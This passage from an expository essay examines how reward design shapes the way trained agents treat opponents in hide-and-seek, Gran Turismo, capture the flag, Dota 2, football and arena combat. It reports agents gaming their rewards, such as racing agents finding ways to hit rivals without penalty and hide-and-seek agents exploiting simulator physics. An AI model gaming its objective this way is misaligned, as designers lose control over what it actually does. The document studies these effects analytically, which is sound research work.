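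0.1 × 0.99³ + 0.99¹⁴ = 0.097 + 0.869 = 0.966

The agent does better by taking the detour, even if the tag makes no difference to who wins. The smallest bonus that makes the detour worthwhile is

(0.99¹⁰ − 0.99¹⁴) / 0.99³ = 0.037

Doubling the tagging bonus from 0.03 to 0.06 would therefore be enough to make an agent turn aside to tag an opponent instead of running straight home. The tagging weight in capture the flag also doubled.

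The detour in this example adds four steps, or about a quarter of a second, since agents acted 15 times a second. The game's standard scoring gives 6 points for a capture and 1 for tagging an opponent without a flag, so the tag bonus is about 0.17 if a capture is worth 1. At that rate, a detour of up to 19 steps, or about 1.3 seconds, would be worthwhile. An agent trained on these rewards might tag an opponent close to its path but wouldn't cross the map to find one.

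Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive. The agent could receive a reward when an opponent goes out of play, but it would lose the same discounted amount by the time the opponent returned. The agent would then gain nothing overall from the tag itself, so only the tag's effect on the flags would matter.

### Rewards for the result alone

With a reward only for winning, the agent would gain nothing from the detour if the tag did not affect the result. A match of capture the flag always lasts five minutes, so the reward would arrive at step 4,500 on either route and be discounted by the same amount.

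The discount factor probably contributed to the failure of capture the flag agents trained only on wins and losses. At 0.99 per step, a win one minute ahead keeps only about a ten-thousandth of its value, so most of what an agent did early in a match could hardly affect the reward it learned from. Dota 2 agents did learn from wins and losses alone, but Berner and colleagues had set the discount so that a win an hour ahead kept about a third of its value. The failure in capture the flag is therefore weak evidence that team games need rewards for attacking opponents.

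Another method is to use intermediate rewards at first and then phase them out. OpenAI's *Competitive self-play* describes one-on-one contests between simulated agents, such as sumo wrestling, that first rewarded agents for things like standing and moving forward. These rewards gradually shrank to zero, leaving only the reward based on winning or losing. The agents still learned to tackle and fake, so these tactics didn't need their own rewards. But tackling helps an agent win such a contest, so this doesn't show that agents would harm opponents when doing so didn't help them.

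### Making agents pay for harm

Some designers have instead penalized agents for harming opponents. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained Gran Turismo Sophy to race cars in a realistic driving game. In its main events, four Sophy cars raced four of the world's best human players, and each team added up its drivers' points. An ordinary race awarded 39 points in total, from 10 for first place down to 1 for eighth, so one team could score more only if the other scored less.

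Each car received rewards for its speed around the track and for improving its position relative to nearby opponents. It lost the same amount when an opponent gained ground on it. As with OpenAI Five's subtraction, an agent could increase its reward by slowing an opponent as well as by going faster itself. Ramming slows an opponent, but racing has rules of sportsmanship, and human judges called stewards penalize drivers who break them.

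Those rules were hard to turn into a reward. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the first test agents were penalized for any collision, whoever caused it, and were sometimes too cautious, braking around opponents or giving way to them. The designers then wrote rules that penalized only collisions the agent had caused, but in every version the agents found ways to hit opponents without being penalized. In a test just over a week before the first event, in July 2021, they pushed other cars out of the way and blocked so aggressively that expert players said they would be disqualified.

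The solution was to sum several penalties. A small one applied to any contact, which closed the loopholes. Another applied to hitting a car from behind and grew with the square of the difference in speed, so doubling the difference quadrupled the penalty. On one track, a third penalty covered collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. At the July event, the agents received two collision penalties and one warning, and the human drivers received one collision penalty.

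In races of four cars against four, the agents became notably more aggressive as Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty. Test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. When Sony AI instead trained an agent with very large penalties, the agent pulled off the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

Across these experiments, the agents' behavior toward opponents varied quite closely with the penalty for contact. We can infer little from this about whether they had any regard for their opponents. The penalty applied equally when an agent was the one that got hit, so an agent that kept its distance was avoiding a penalty to itself.

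An agent's conduct depended on the opponents it had trained against as well as on the penalties for collisions. Agents that had trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they raced Sophy. Those that had trained against accident-prone opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive.

Costs can also differ between teammates and opponents. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a team of pursuers tries to catch a fleeing drone, the evader, in nets that hang below them. These are the main rewards:

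| Event | Each pursuer | Evader |
|---|---|---|
| A net catches the evader | 10 | −10 |
| Each time step | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| A pursuer's body touches the evader's body | −0.1, for the pursuer involved | −0.1 |
| Two pursuers collide | −10, and the episode ends | 0 |
| A drone crashes or leaves the arena | −30 if it is the pursuer's own crash | −30 if it is the evader's own crash |

A pursuer's penalty for hitting a teammate is 100 times its penalty for a moment's contact with the evader. The designers had practical reasons for this difference, so it doesn't show a lower regard for outsiders. A mild penalty for contact with the evader let the pursuers learn to avoid it gradually while they concentrated on catching. Mild penalties for collisions between pursuers had made the team slower to learn tactics in which it spreads out. The evader also receives a penalty of 0.1 for contact, so the pursuer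 gets no advantage from the evader's loss.

The designers gave neither side a reward for the other's crash, because they wanted the agents to pursue and evade, not to make their opponents crash. If the rewards had been strictly zero-sum, the pursuers would have received 30 for an evader's crash, three times the reward for a catch. The pursuers still have a small incentive to force a crash, because it ends the episode and spares them the remaining penalty of 0.04 per step.

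Agents can also hamper an opponent without any reward for doing so. In *CoMaTrack*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained two robot dogs, a tracker and its opponent, to follow the same person. The tracker received the most reward at 2.25 meters from the person and a penalty for colliding with its opponent or coming too close to it. The opponent received the most reward at 1.25 meters. Its distance reward did not depend on blocking the tracker, but a robot that stays so close to the person tends to cross the tracker's path and obstruct its view.

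In a more extreme case, the best-trained evader drone faced pursuers that had practiced only against a scripted target, and a pursuer crashed in 84 percent of episodes. The evader earned nothing from these crashes, and because a crash ended the episode, it also lost the reward for surviving longer. A high rate of damage to opponents is therefore not enough to show that an agent's reward favored the damage.

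## Hide-and-seek: what the two teams learned to do to each other

Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, Baker and colleagues rewarded the hide-and-seek agents based only on whether a seeker could see a hider. The agents got no intermediate rewards for actions such as moving a box, blocking a doorway or getting in an opponent's way. Intermediate rewards make the Dota 2 and capture the flag results hard to interpret, but if the hide-and-seek agents treated their opponents harshly, it wasn't because they received a bonus for it.

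### The rules

Each game lasts 240 steps and has one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The first 96 steps (40 percent) are a preparation phase, during which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gains or loses one point and every seeker gets the opposite, so a hider's total can range from −144 to 144.

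Agents can grab and move objects or lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. This rule favors the hiders, who have the arena to themselves during the preparation phase and can lock objects before the seekers reach them. Without the rule, seekers could unlock whatever stood in their way.

The reward does not depend on how many hiders are in view. Once a seeker sees one hider, finding the others earns its team nothing more, though it helps if the first one gets away. Seekers that hunted down the rest anyway might be showing excess harm. But the game statistics Baker and colleagues tracked during training are about boxes and ramps, such as how far agents moved them. The evidence on what the agents did to one another comes mostly from descriptions and videos of the games.

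### Six stages of play

Baker and colleagues identified six stages, each of which pushed the other team to adapt. The table shows roughly how many games of training preceded each stage. The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

| Stage | Games played before it | What the agents do | What this acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Few | Seekers chase hiders, who run away | The opponents |
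| Shelter building | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | The team's own shelter |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump in | The opponents' shelter |
| Ramp defense | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | The opponents' tools |
| Box surfing | 380 to 390 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter | The opponents' shelter |
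| Surf defense | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | The opponents' tools |

Of these strategies, only chasing works directly on the opponents, while the others work through objects. A seeker that climbs into a shelter only needs to see the hiders, not touch them or damage the shelter.

Ramp defense and surf defense take something away from the other team. The hiders don't need the ramps and lock them only to keep the seekers from using them. Suppose that seekers with a ramp get into the shelter 40 steps after the preparation phase and keep a hider in view from then on. Each hider then scores 40 − 104 = −64. If the ramps are locked out of reach and the shelter holds, each hider scores 144. Locking the ramps therefore raises each hider's score by 208 points and lowers each seeker's by the same amount, and in a zero-sum game like this even a benevolent team would do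 it.

According to Quanta Magazine, the hiders sometimes took the ramps into their shelter instead. This had the same effect on the seekers, although it looks more like hoarding than sabotage.

How the hiders treated the seekers also depended on how long both teams had trained. After 25 million games, the hiders seemed only to protect themselves, but after 110 million they disabled the seekers' equipment before the chase began. The reward had not changed, but the seekers had learned to climb, so a shelter alone no longer kept the hiders out of sight.

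A tactic may be missing only because training was too small. In its account of the project, OpenAI compared training runs with different batch sizes, the amount of experience used for each update of the network. In the runs with the two smallest batches, the hiders never learned ramp defense within the number of games allowed. From those runs alone, it would have seemed that hiders never interfere with the seekers' tools.

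OpenAI also placed agents in the same kind of world but replaced the hide-and-seek reward with one for reaching situations they had rarely met before. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. To develop these tactics, agents therefore needed not only movable boxes but also opponents, or at least a reward that gave them a reason to block someone's view.

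### How the hiders shared the work

The hiders have 96 steps to deal with the ramps, lock the spare boxes and build a shelter. A team can divide these jobs. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

Each additional hider therefore added less locking than the one before. On average, each member of a pair locked 63% as much as a lone hider, and each member of a trio locked 45% as much. Teammates may have taken on other jobs, such as moving ramps, or they may have run short of boxes worth locking.

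The team reward makes this division of labor worthwhile. When a hider carries a ramp to the far edge of the arena, its teammates earn exactly as much from it as the hider does. The hider also has to get back in time, because the whole team loses its point if even one hider is in view.

Larger teams kept more equipment from their opponents. This resembles parochial altruism, but the limited time before the seekers start to move explains it just as well, because more hiders can lock more boxes in that time, whatever their attitude to the seekers.

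### Trapping the seekers

Baker and colleagues also tried a variant called food protection, in which the hiders dealt with their opponents much more directly. Three hiders play against two seekers in an arena with 50 food pellets. The seekers earn reward from the food, and the hiders receive the negative of that reward. The hiders only have to keep the seekers from the food and no longer have to stay out of sight. As in the main game, the seekers cannot move at first.

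The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in. The designers had expected the hiders to build a fort around the food instead.

The hiders moved their opponents around like boxes and then imprisoned them. This comes closest, of everything the agents did in these experiments, to what people would call mistreatment. But the reward did not favor imprisoning the seekers over shutting them out. The seekers earn nothing and the hiders lose nothing whether a trap holds both seekers for the whole game or a fort keeps them from all the food.

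The trap probably had practical advantages over a fort. Seekers cannot resist being trapped while they are unable to move, and a corner already provides two of the walls. A trap also protects every pellet, wherever it lies. Seekers shut out of a fort can keep looking for a way in and may find a tool that helps them, as they did with the ramps in the main game, while trapped seekers can reach very little.

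Even a small difference in reliability would have been enough for training to favor the trap. Suppose a fort fails in one game out of ten, and the seekers then eat 20 pellets. If the hiders lose one point per pellet, they lose an average of 2 points per game with the fort. With a trap that fails half as often and has the same consequences when it fails, they lose an average of 1 point. The hiders would then learn to build traps even though they gained nothing from the confinement itself.

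The trapping went beyond what the designers foresaw. The hiders confined the seekers to protect their own reward, and the seekers lost only the food that the hiders had to keep from them, so the trapping does not show excess harm. It also does not show that the hiders had acquired a disposition to confine others, because confining the seekers helped them in every game they trained on. An experimenter could test for this disposition by putting the food where no seeker could ever reach it and seeing whether the hiders still built the trap.

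In the main game, the hiders typically built a shelter for themselves, although walling in the seekers would also have worked, since a seeker behind boxes cannot see anyone. One likely reason is that a shelter keeps out any number of seekers, while a trap has to hold every one of them. Another is that hiders in the main game have to hide, whereas in food protection they can stand in the open and use all their walls to enclose the seekers. Neither explanation requires the hiders in food protection to have been more hostile than those in the main game.

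#### When the hiders could earn food too

In two other variants, Baker and colleagues let the hiders earn reward from food as well as from staying hidden. In food protection, by contrast, a pellet mattered to the hiders only because a seeker might eat it, so the hiders could do well only if the seekers did badly.

Unless the seekers lose whatever the hiders gain from food, these variants are no longer zero-sum, because the teams' combined reward rises when the hiders eat more. The hiders can also get less food if they spend time on the seekers. This makes the variants better suited to testing for excess harm.

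Suppose the hiders have shut the seekers in securely. In food protection the hiders then have nothing else to do, so a hider that stays to guard the trap gives up nothing, and we learn nothing from its choice to stay. If it could be eating instead, it would give up food for every step it stood guard. If it still stayed after long training, and guarding did not make an escape less likely, it would be giving up food to watch its opponents. Even that would not prove spite, because being watched would not make the trapped seekers worse off.

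### Loopholes in the physics

Some of the agents' tactics exploited errors in the simulated physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, distinguishes two kinds of loophole. In the first, an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. In the second, the reward describes what the designers want, but the agent earns it in a way they did not know the environment allowed. The paper places hide-and-seek mainly in the second group.

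Box surfing is the best-known case. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do this even off the ground. A seeker on top of a box could therefore grab the box and push itself along, and the box moved with it. According to Quanta Magazine, this surprised the researchers, unlike the first four stages.

The hiders found loopholes too. In early versions, the arena had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away backward, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would then always win, while Packt Hub, summarizing OpenAI's account, says hiders learned the tactic in rare cases. Both can be right if hiders seldom learned the tactic but always won once they had. The designers put walls around the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

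Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

These tricks reveal a lot about the simulator but very little about how the agents treated each other. A seeker that rides a box over a wall is trying to see the hiders, just like one that climbs a ramp.

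Pushing a ramp out of the arena takes a tool away from the seekers. It has the same purpose as locking the ramp, and the reward treats the two alike. Removing ramps could also help to identify leftover habits. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so the seekers cannot surf once every ramp is gone. If the hiders still locked every spare box, they might be doing so out of habit or as a precaution that takes little effort. Counting locked boxes with and without ramps in the arena would at least show whether the hiders kept locking them.

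The hiders trapped the seekers by taking advantage of the rule that keeps seekers still during the preparation phase. This did not depend on an error in the physics, since the simulator is meant to let agents push things. It also was not exploitation in the game-theoretic sense, because the rule held every seeker still, however well it played. If the designers had fixed the seekers to the ground during that phase, the hiders might have built the expected fort.

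### Five transfer tests, none with another agent

Baker and colleagues tested whether their agents could apply what they had learned from hide-and-seek to new tasks. They continued training the agents on five such tasks and compared them with two other groups. One group started from scratch, and the other had first trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

| Test | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
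| Object counting | Stay still and keep track of how many objects have moved out of sight to the left or right |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order that it has to discover, using ramps to get from room to room |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder |

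The hide-and-seek agents did better than both comparison groups on lock and return, sequential lock and construction from blueprint, but not on the other two tasks. OpenAI describes the improvement as modest and suggests that the agents' skills were hard to reuse because they were tied to the situations in which the agents had learned them.

The shelter-construction result is striking because building shelters was what the hiders had practiced most visibly. The ability had served them in hundreds of millions of games, but it gave them no clear advantage when the task was to protect a cylinder with no opponents around. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, asked whether such projects aim to produce agents for one particular niche or agents that can solve problems they have never met.

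The tests cannot confirm that hostility toward opponents carries over as poorly as the building skill did, though one might expect it to. The agent was alone in each test, so a habit of blocking or trapping others could have survived the change of task without affecting any of the scores.

A test of how an agent treats others would need a neutral second agent. Any leftover interference would be easiest to see at the very start, because the agents in these tests kept learning, and a new reward could gradually train away an old habit.

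### Replications and later versions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, repeated the study in a simpler arena with one box, one ramp and one room with a door. Two hiders play against one seeker, which starts outside the room. The first four stages appeared again, from running and chasing to ramp defense.

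The arena is simple enough that researchers know its equilibrium strategies, and Chen and colleagues' agents reached this equilibrium at the end of the four stages. Hiders that keep the ramp from the seeker are therefore playing as well as possible, at least in this arena, and a hostile disposition isn't needed to explain any of their behavior.

Chen and colleagues also changed the training method so that games often start from a situation that the agents have met before and can currently learn a lot from, whereas ordinary self-play always starts from the beginning of a game. The method favors situations where the agents' estimates of their future reward are changing fast or disagree with each other. While the hiders are learning to build a fort, for example, many games begin with the hiders already inside the room. Training this way took half as much experience as ordinary self-play with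 the same learning algorithm. The same four stages still appeared, which suggests that they depend more on the structure of the game than on the training method.

The two surfing stages did not appear in this arena. It has only one box, which the hiders need for the door, so the seeker has none to ride. Baker and colleagues also saw fewer stages when they made their own arena less varied.

Repeating the full study would now take far less computing time. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the environment, with three hiders and two seekers, to run on a graphics card at more than 1.9 million steps per second. They estimate that one card could run the 115 billion steps needed for every stage in about a day and a half, and that shelters and ramp use would appear within four hours. Those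 early stages alone would take 40 days with the original simulator on a fast desktop processor. They measured speed and did not report how trained agents behaved, but a simulator this fast would make it practical to repeat the training many times and count how often hiders block, push or confine seekers.

More recent work has moved away from teams. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a pretrained AI model plays both roles, one hider against one seeker. The hider arranges the scene, then hands over to the seeker. Each sees the arena only through generated images and acts by writing short computer programs. The model's network does not change between games. After every round of five games, each side reviews its play and adds written lessons to a "playbook" it can consult in later rounds.

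The hiders built a shelter with panels by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (within 50 games). The researchers caution against comparing these numbers directly with the 25 million and 100 million games the 2019 agents needed. Those agents started with random networks and had to learn how objects behave, while the pretrained model had already learned about walls and ramps. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment.

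*AgentGarten* highlights three behaviors: a hider blocking an entrance with a panel, a seeker climbing over a wall with a ramp, and a seeker moving the ramp closer after a failed jump. All three involve using objects, not handling the opponent. The hider finishes before the seeker takes over, so the two also have fewer chances to interfere with each other than in the original game. The playbooks offer a new kind of evidence, because researchers could read what each side wrote about its opponent and check whether the lessons go beyond hiding and finding, although an agent's written lessons may not capture everything that drives its play.

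A seeker can also try to influence what its opponent does. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), one wheeled robot seeks and another hides. In the computer version, a simulated human controls the hider. The hider privately follows one of several possible routes. The seeker knows the possible routes but not which one the hider chose, and it tries to influence the hider into revealing its strategy. This is subtler than chasing or blocking, but the researchers designed the seeker to influence its opponent, so it is not evidence that agents learn manipulation as a by-product of playing to win.

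Large search teams have also become easier to study. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) presents a simulator for up to 20 searchers, intended for problems such as search and rescue. Its hiders can stay put, move at random or play against the searchers in a zero-sum game. Researchers could train searchers against hiders that play against them, then switch to hiders that move at random and see which parts of the searchers' behavior stay the same.

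## Capture the flag, Dota 2, football and arena combat: how trained teams play against opponents

Most tactics in hide-and-seek use boxes and ramps. In capture the flag, Dota 2, football and arena combat, agents also act on each other directly, by tagging, killing, blocking or drawing out an opponent. Whether such an act goes beyond what winning requires depends on the rules, for example on how soon a victim returns and how much its absence helps the other team. It also matters how researchers measured the play, or described it with words like "camping" and "aggressive" that come from human players.

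### Capture the flag: 32 kinds of play

Tags affect the result of a match only through the flags. A tagged player is out of play for a while and drops any flag they are carrying. The team that owns the flag can then return it to its base by touching it, but the carrier's teammate can also pick it up and keep carrying it.

Jaderberg and colleagues developed an automatic way to describe what their agents did. For each kind of agent, they recorded 1,000 matches in which two copies played two of the game's scripted bots at the middle of five skill levels. They cut the matches into two-second clips of 30 steps each. For every step they noted 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in, whether it could see an opponent, where the flags were and whether it had just tagged someone. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical method sorted the clips into 32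 clusters. Many clusters matched tactics that human players would recognize.

Three behaviours show how play changed over 450,000 training games of capture the flag. Waiting in the opponents' base appeared early. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then almost disappeared. Defending the home base became more frequent again near the end, as the agents evolved a larger penalty for opponents' captures.

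How these agents behave therefore depends on how long they have trained. Their play was most similar to human play after about 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. Habits that were prominent at one stage could disappear later, even though the game had not changed.

The clusters show where an agent was and what happened around it, but not whether a tag affected the match. The recordings also show only how the agents treated scripted bots, which never learn, rather than the other trained agents.

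### Camping in the opponents' base

Among human players, camping usually means waiting in one place to ambush others, and spawn camping means killing them as they return to the game. Both have a bad reputation. Jaderberg and colleagues use "opponent base camping" more narrowly, to mean waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. An agent already there can take the flag at once instead of crossing the map again. The tactic would work just as well with no opponents in the base.

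But tagged players also reappear in their own base. An agent waiting there for the flag will meet them, and if it tags them to protect itself, it will appear to be spawn camping. The two can't be distinguished from the published frequencies, but they could be from the underlying data, which include both the agent's room and its tags. Researchers could count the tags that agents made in the opponents' base while the flag was away, and check how often the agents then picked up the flag.

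Agents learned to wait in the opponents' base only if their networks worked on two timescales, one fast and one slow. Agents without the slow part did not learn this tactic, even though they played the same game and also had evolved rewards, so the tactic depended on the network's design as well as on the game and its rewards.

### Tagging speed and accuracy

The trained agents succeeded in 80 percent of their valid attempts to tag, compared with 48 percent for humans. On average, they tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after it came into view, while humans took 559 milliseconds. Jaderberg and colleagues call this delay a proxy for reaction time, because a player may already be facing the spot where an opponent appears.

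These numbers measure skill. An agent that rarely tagged anyone could also have an accuracy of 80 percent. To measure how ready agents are to attack, researchers would need to know how often they pass up a chance to tag. Only 0.5 percent of the agents' tags were at long range, compared with 17 percent of the humans' tags, but this is probably because the agents saw the game at a much lower resolution, not because they were holding back.

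In one experiment, the researchers randomly cancelled some of the agents' tags without retraining the agents. When this cut the agents' tagging accuracy from 80 to 40 percent, their chance of beating the mid-level bots fell from about 100 to 90 percent. The agents could therefore have missed many tags and still won most games against these bots. But the additional tags were not excess harm, because an agent cannot know beforehand which tag will prevent a capture, and together the tags raised its chance of winning.

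The last minutes of one-sided matches would be a better place to look for excess harm. Pairs of trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per match than pairs of humans, so the result of many matches must have been clear well before the end. But even if the agents kept tagging opponents after that point, their rewards would explain it. Their internal rewards for tagging did not shrink when they were ahead, and their discount factor reduced a reward 30 seconds away to about 1 percent of its value, so they had little reason to play differently once the match was won.

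### Dota 2: fighting when ahead

The evidence on how OpenAI Five treated its opponents in Dota 2 comes mainly from human players' comments and a few analyzed scenes. Berner and colleagues say its playing style is difficult to analyze rigorously and think the shaped rewards probably influenced it.

Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to gathering resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if the enemy avoided those fights, OpenAI Five fell behind and could not recover, often losing after more than 45 minutes. Later in training, it still relied on group battles and put pressure on opponents when it was well ahead, but it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind.

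The agents fought when they were likely to do well, which is evidence against indiscriminate aggression but not against spite, because a spiteful team would also avoid fights it expected to lose.

Berner and colleagues also write that OpenAI Five was good at judging when an "aggressive attack" by a hero with little health left was worth the risk, a situation in which humans tend to be cautious. "Aggressive" here describes how much danger the hero accepts, not how much harm it does to the enemy.

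### The chase from the tower

The clearest example of a possibly excessive attack is a chase in OpenAI Five's first game against OG, the world champions. All five of the AI's heroes were attacking a tower that was about to fall when a few of OG's heroes arrived to save it, and most of the attackers chased them.

The chase may have helped OpenAI Five win. Defenders who are running away cannot save the tower, and if they die, they cannot immediately defend the next building. In the same game, the humans also chased away two of OpenAI Five's heroes who were attacking another tower, but creeps destroyed it half a minute later.

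The rewards for kills could also explain the chase. In training, every hero received at least 2.25 when its team destroyed a tower, wherever the hero was. The heroes that left would therefore lose nothing as long as the tower still fell. A typical kill was worth about 0.6 to each hero by the end of training, and both rewards shrank at the same rate as a match went on. A certain kill would have justified lowering the chance of destroying the tower by up to

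0.6 / 2.25 = 27 percentage points

For the most valuable towers, worth 4.5, the limit would be 13 points. Since this tower was about to fall, the risk was probably smaller than that, so the training rewards may well have favored the chase.

It is impossible to tell from one replay which explanation is right, because both predict the same behavior. In their published description, Berner and colleagues do not say whether the chase led to a kill. They chose the scene to illustrate the network's predictions, so it may not be typical. They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether an agent is planning to attack a tower or just doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

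An experiment could restart the game from this moment many times, with the heroes free to chase in half of the runs and held at the tower in the other half. If chasing did not raise the chance of winning, it would be excess harm. Training agents without rewards for kills could then show whether those rewards caused the chasing.

Human opponents also make it harder to see what agents do once a match is effectively won, because people often quit. When OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in April 2019, it won 7,215 games, and its opponents abandoned 3,140 of those.

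### Football: intercepting, luring and blocking

In football, agents can often stop their opponents just by taking the ball. Su and colleagues saw this in a match on a real pitch, where a trained robot defender intercepted the ball and counterattacked against another trained robot and its human teammate.

The more elaborate tactics against opponents appeared in simulated two-against-one training games. In one, an attacker waited with the ball while its teammate moved ahead. When the defender came closer, the attacker passed to the teammate, which scored. Su and colleagues describe this as luring the defender. In another, one attacker blocked the defender's path so its teammate could get by and pass the ball forward. Once the attackers learned this, the defender could hardly get to the ball.

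The attacker could have learned to stand still with the ball without representing what the defender believes, and so without the intent to mislead that "luring" suggests. At the start of training, some of the defenders it faced followed a handwritten rule to always walk toward the ball, so standing still with it would always draw them closer. If the attacker waits only when the defender is far enough away for the pause to help, it at least takes the defender's position into account.

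Blocking has a more direct explanation in the rewards. Su and colleagues did not reward coordination itself, but they penalized a robot with a weight of 5 when an opponent was near the ball and a weight of 3 when the robot was too close to another robot. On these weights alone, a robot benefits from standing close to a defender if that keeps the defender away from the ball. A goal had a weight of 1,000, so blocking would also be worthwhile if it even slightly raised the chance of scoring.

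The robots' apparent gentleness was also partly built in. A fixed rule predicted collisions and stopped the robots from walking into each other, both in training and on the pitch, so the lack of barging does not show that they had learned to be careful with opponents.

In 2021, Liu and colleagues trained humanoid players in a two-a-side football game that simulates physical contact but has no fouls. The players learned to jostle with opponents, which might count as rough play in a human match. Without fouls, they had no chance to learn which contact human players would consider unacceptable.

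### Arena combat: rules that favor attacking

In Hawili and colleagues' five-a-side combat game, each tournament team has a Mage, a Warrior, a Hunter and a Rogue, which attack in different ways, and a Priest, which can only heal. Dead agents return in groups every five time steps. For the first three steps after they return, a shield prevents enemies from seeing or targeting them. The designers added the shield to stop spawn camping, which means attacking opponents as they return, so if trained teams never attack opponents during those three steps, that isn't a sign of restraint.

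Another rule encourages teams to attack close to where their opponents return. A kill normally earns one point, but it earns two if the victim dies in its own "Red Zone", a strip along its end of the map. A team that hides at home therefore risks giving its opponents two points for each death. A team can also get the 20 points it needs with only ten kills if they all happen in the opponents' Red Zone.

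The game itself rewards only the final result, but the six teams that Hawili and colleagues trained also received smaller rewards along the way. These are the ones most relevant to opponents:

| Event | Reward in training | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning or losing the game | 1 or −1 | Every agent on the team |
| An enemy's death | 0.05 | Each agent that hit it in that time step, and any Priest that usefully healed one of them |
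| An enemy's death in its own Red Zone | 0.10 more | The same agents |
| Damage to an enemy | 0.001 per health point | The attacker |

An agent that took part in 20 kills would earn at least as much for them as for winning, which is worth 1 point. High kill counts among these teams are therefore not evidence of how agents would play if they were rewarded only for the result.

In earlier training, without the rewards and penalties linked to the Red Zones, the teams learned to hide at home. The designers changed the rewards to prevent this, so the trained teams' readiness to attack came partly from the designers' choice.

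### What stronger teams do differently

The six trained teams and three scripted ones played 7,200 tournament games against each other. Hawili and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare the teams' strength with their behaviour in these games. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it is 1 if the stronger of any two teams always shows more of the behaviour.

| Measure | Correlation with strength |
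|---|---|
| Kills per 100 time steps | 0.02 |
| Time steps with two or more attackers | −0.02 |
| Deaths per 100 time steps | −0.83 |
| Damage to enemies slowed by a teammate | 0.88 |
| Share of kills with two or more helpers | 0.85 |

The stronger teams died less and made better use of what their teammates had set up, but they did not kill at a higher rate. Only nine teams took part, and Hawili and colleagues treat these correlations as exploratory because they tested 138 measures at once.

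The logs also record whom the strongest trained team attacked in three games against a human expert. When the enemy Priest was one of several possible targets, only 5 percent of the team's attacks were on the Priest, compared with 32 percent expected from random choice. The team may simply have learned to prefer the Rogue, which received 88 percent of the attacks when it was among the possible targets, so sparing the Priest, an unarmed healer, isn't necessarily chivalry. It may also just have been poor play, since the expert attacked the Priest about as often as chance would predict and won all three games.

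### A language model that rarely attacked

Hawili and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, control all five agents of a team. At each time step it received the rules, one agent's view and a list of that agent's legal actions. It had no memory of earlier turns. It played 90 games against the nine tournament teams, drew 13 and lost the rest. Its agents killed five opponents across all 90 games and died an average of 10.8 times per game.

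The model chose no attack in 94.7 percent of its legal replies. That figure overstates how often it passed up an attack, because it includes turns when no enemy was within reach and all the turns of the Priest, who cannot attack. The model's team was still much less active than the trained teams, which used a basic ability (a heal, for the Priest) on roughly 38 percent of their agents' turns in games against the model.

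Incompetence seems to explain the model's play better than an attempt to avoid conflict does. About 62 percent of its moves were toward the enemy's side of the map, and nearly all the others were north. It was also a small model, and the researchers ran it without step-by-step reasoning. A fairer measure of restraint would be how often the model declined an attack on its list of legal actions, counted separately for each of the four classes that can attack.

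The scoring rewarded what looks like harsh treatment of this weak opponent. About 80 percent of the trained teams' kills took place in the victims' own Red Zone, where kills earned double points, and a team that stopped attacking with a large lead would only draw. Six of the 60 games between the trained teams and the model ended in draws, probably because the trained teams failed to score in time. Mercy is a less likely explanation, since a draw earned them less than a win.

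### When tactics have human names

The scripted bots in Quake III Arena have settings called "aggression", "vengefulness" and "camper", and a programmer chose the number for each. A mid-level bot, for example, has a vengefulness of 0.5. A trained agent has no such setting, so calling it vengeful is a guess about its motives from its behavior.

The bots' settings also link hostility to skill. From the lowest level to the highest, aggression and vengefulness both rise from 0.1 to 1, and the bots' aim improves. In a trained agent, faster and more accurate tagging need not have anything to do with hostility, though someone used to these bots may expect better players to be more hostile.

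Describing agents' behavior in human terms is still useful, since "home base defense" is easier to understand than a cluster number. But these terms can imply a motive or moral judgment that nobody measured. "Camping" suggests unfair play, "luring" suggests deceit, and "chose not to attack" suggests that an attack was possible. It is safer to report what happened, how often it happened and how often it could have happened.

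### Counting harm that changes nothing

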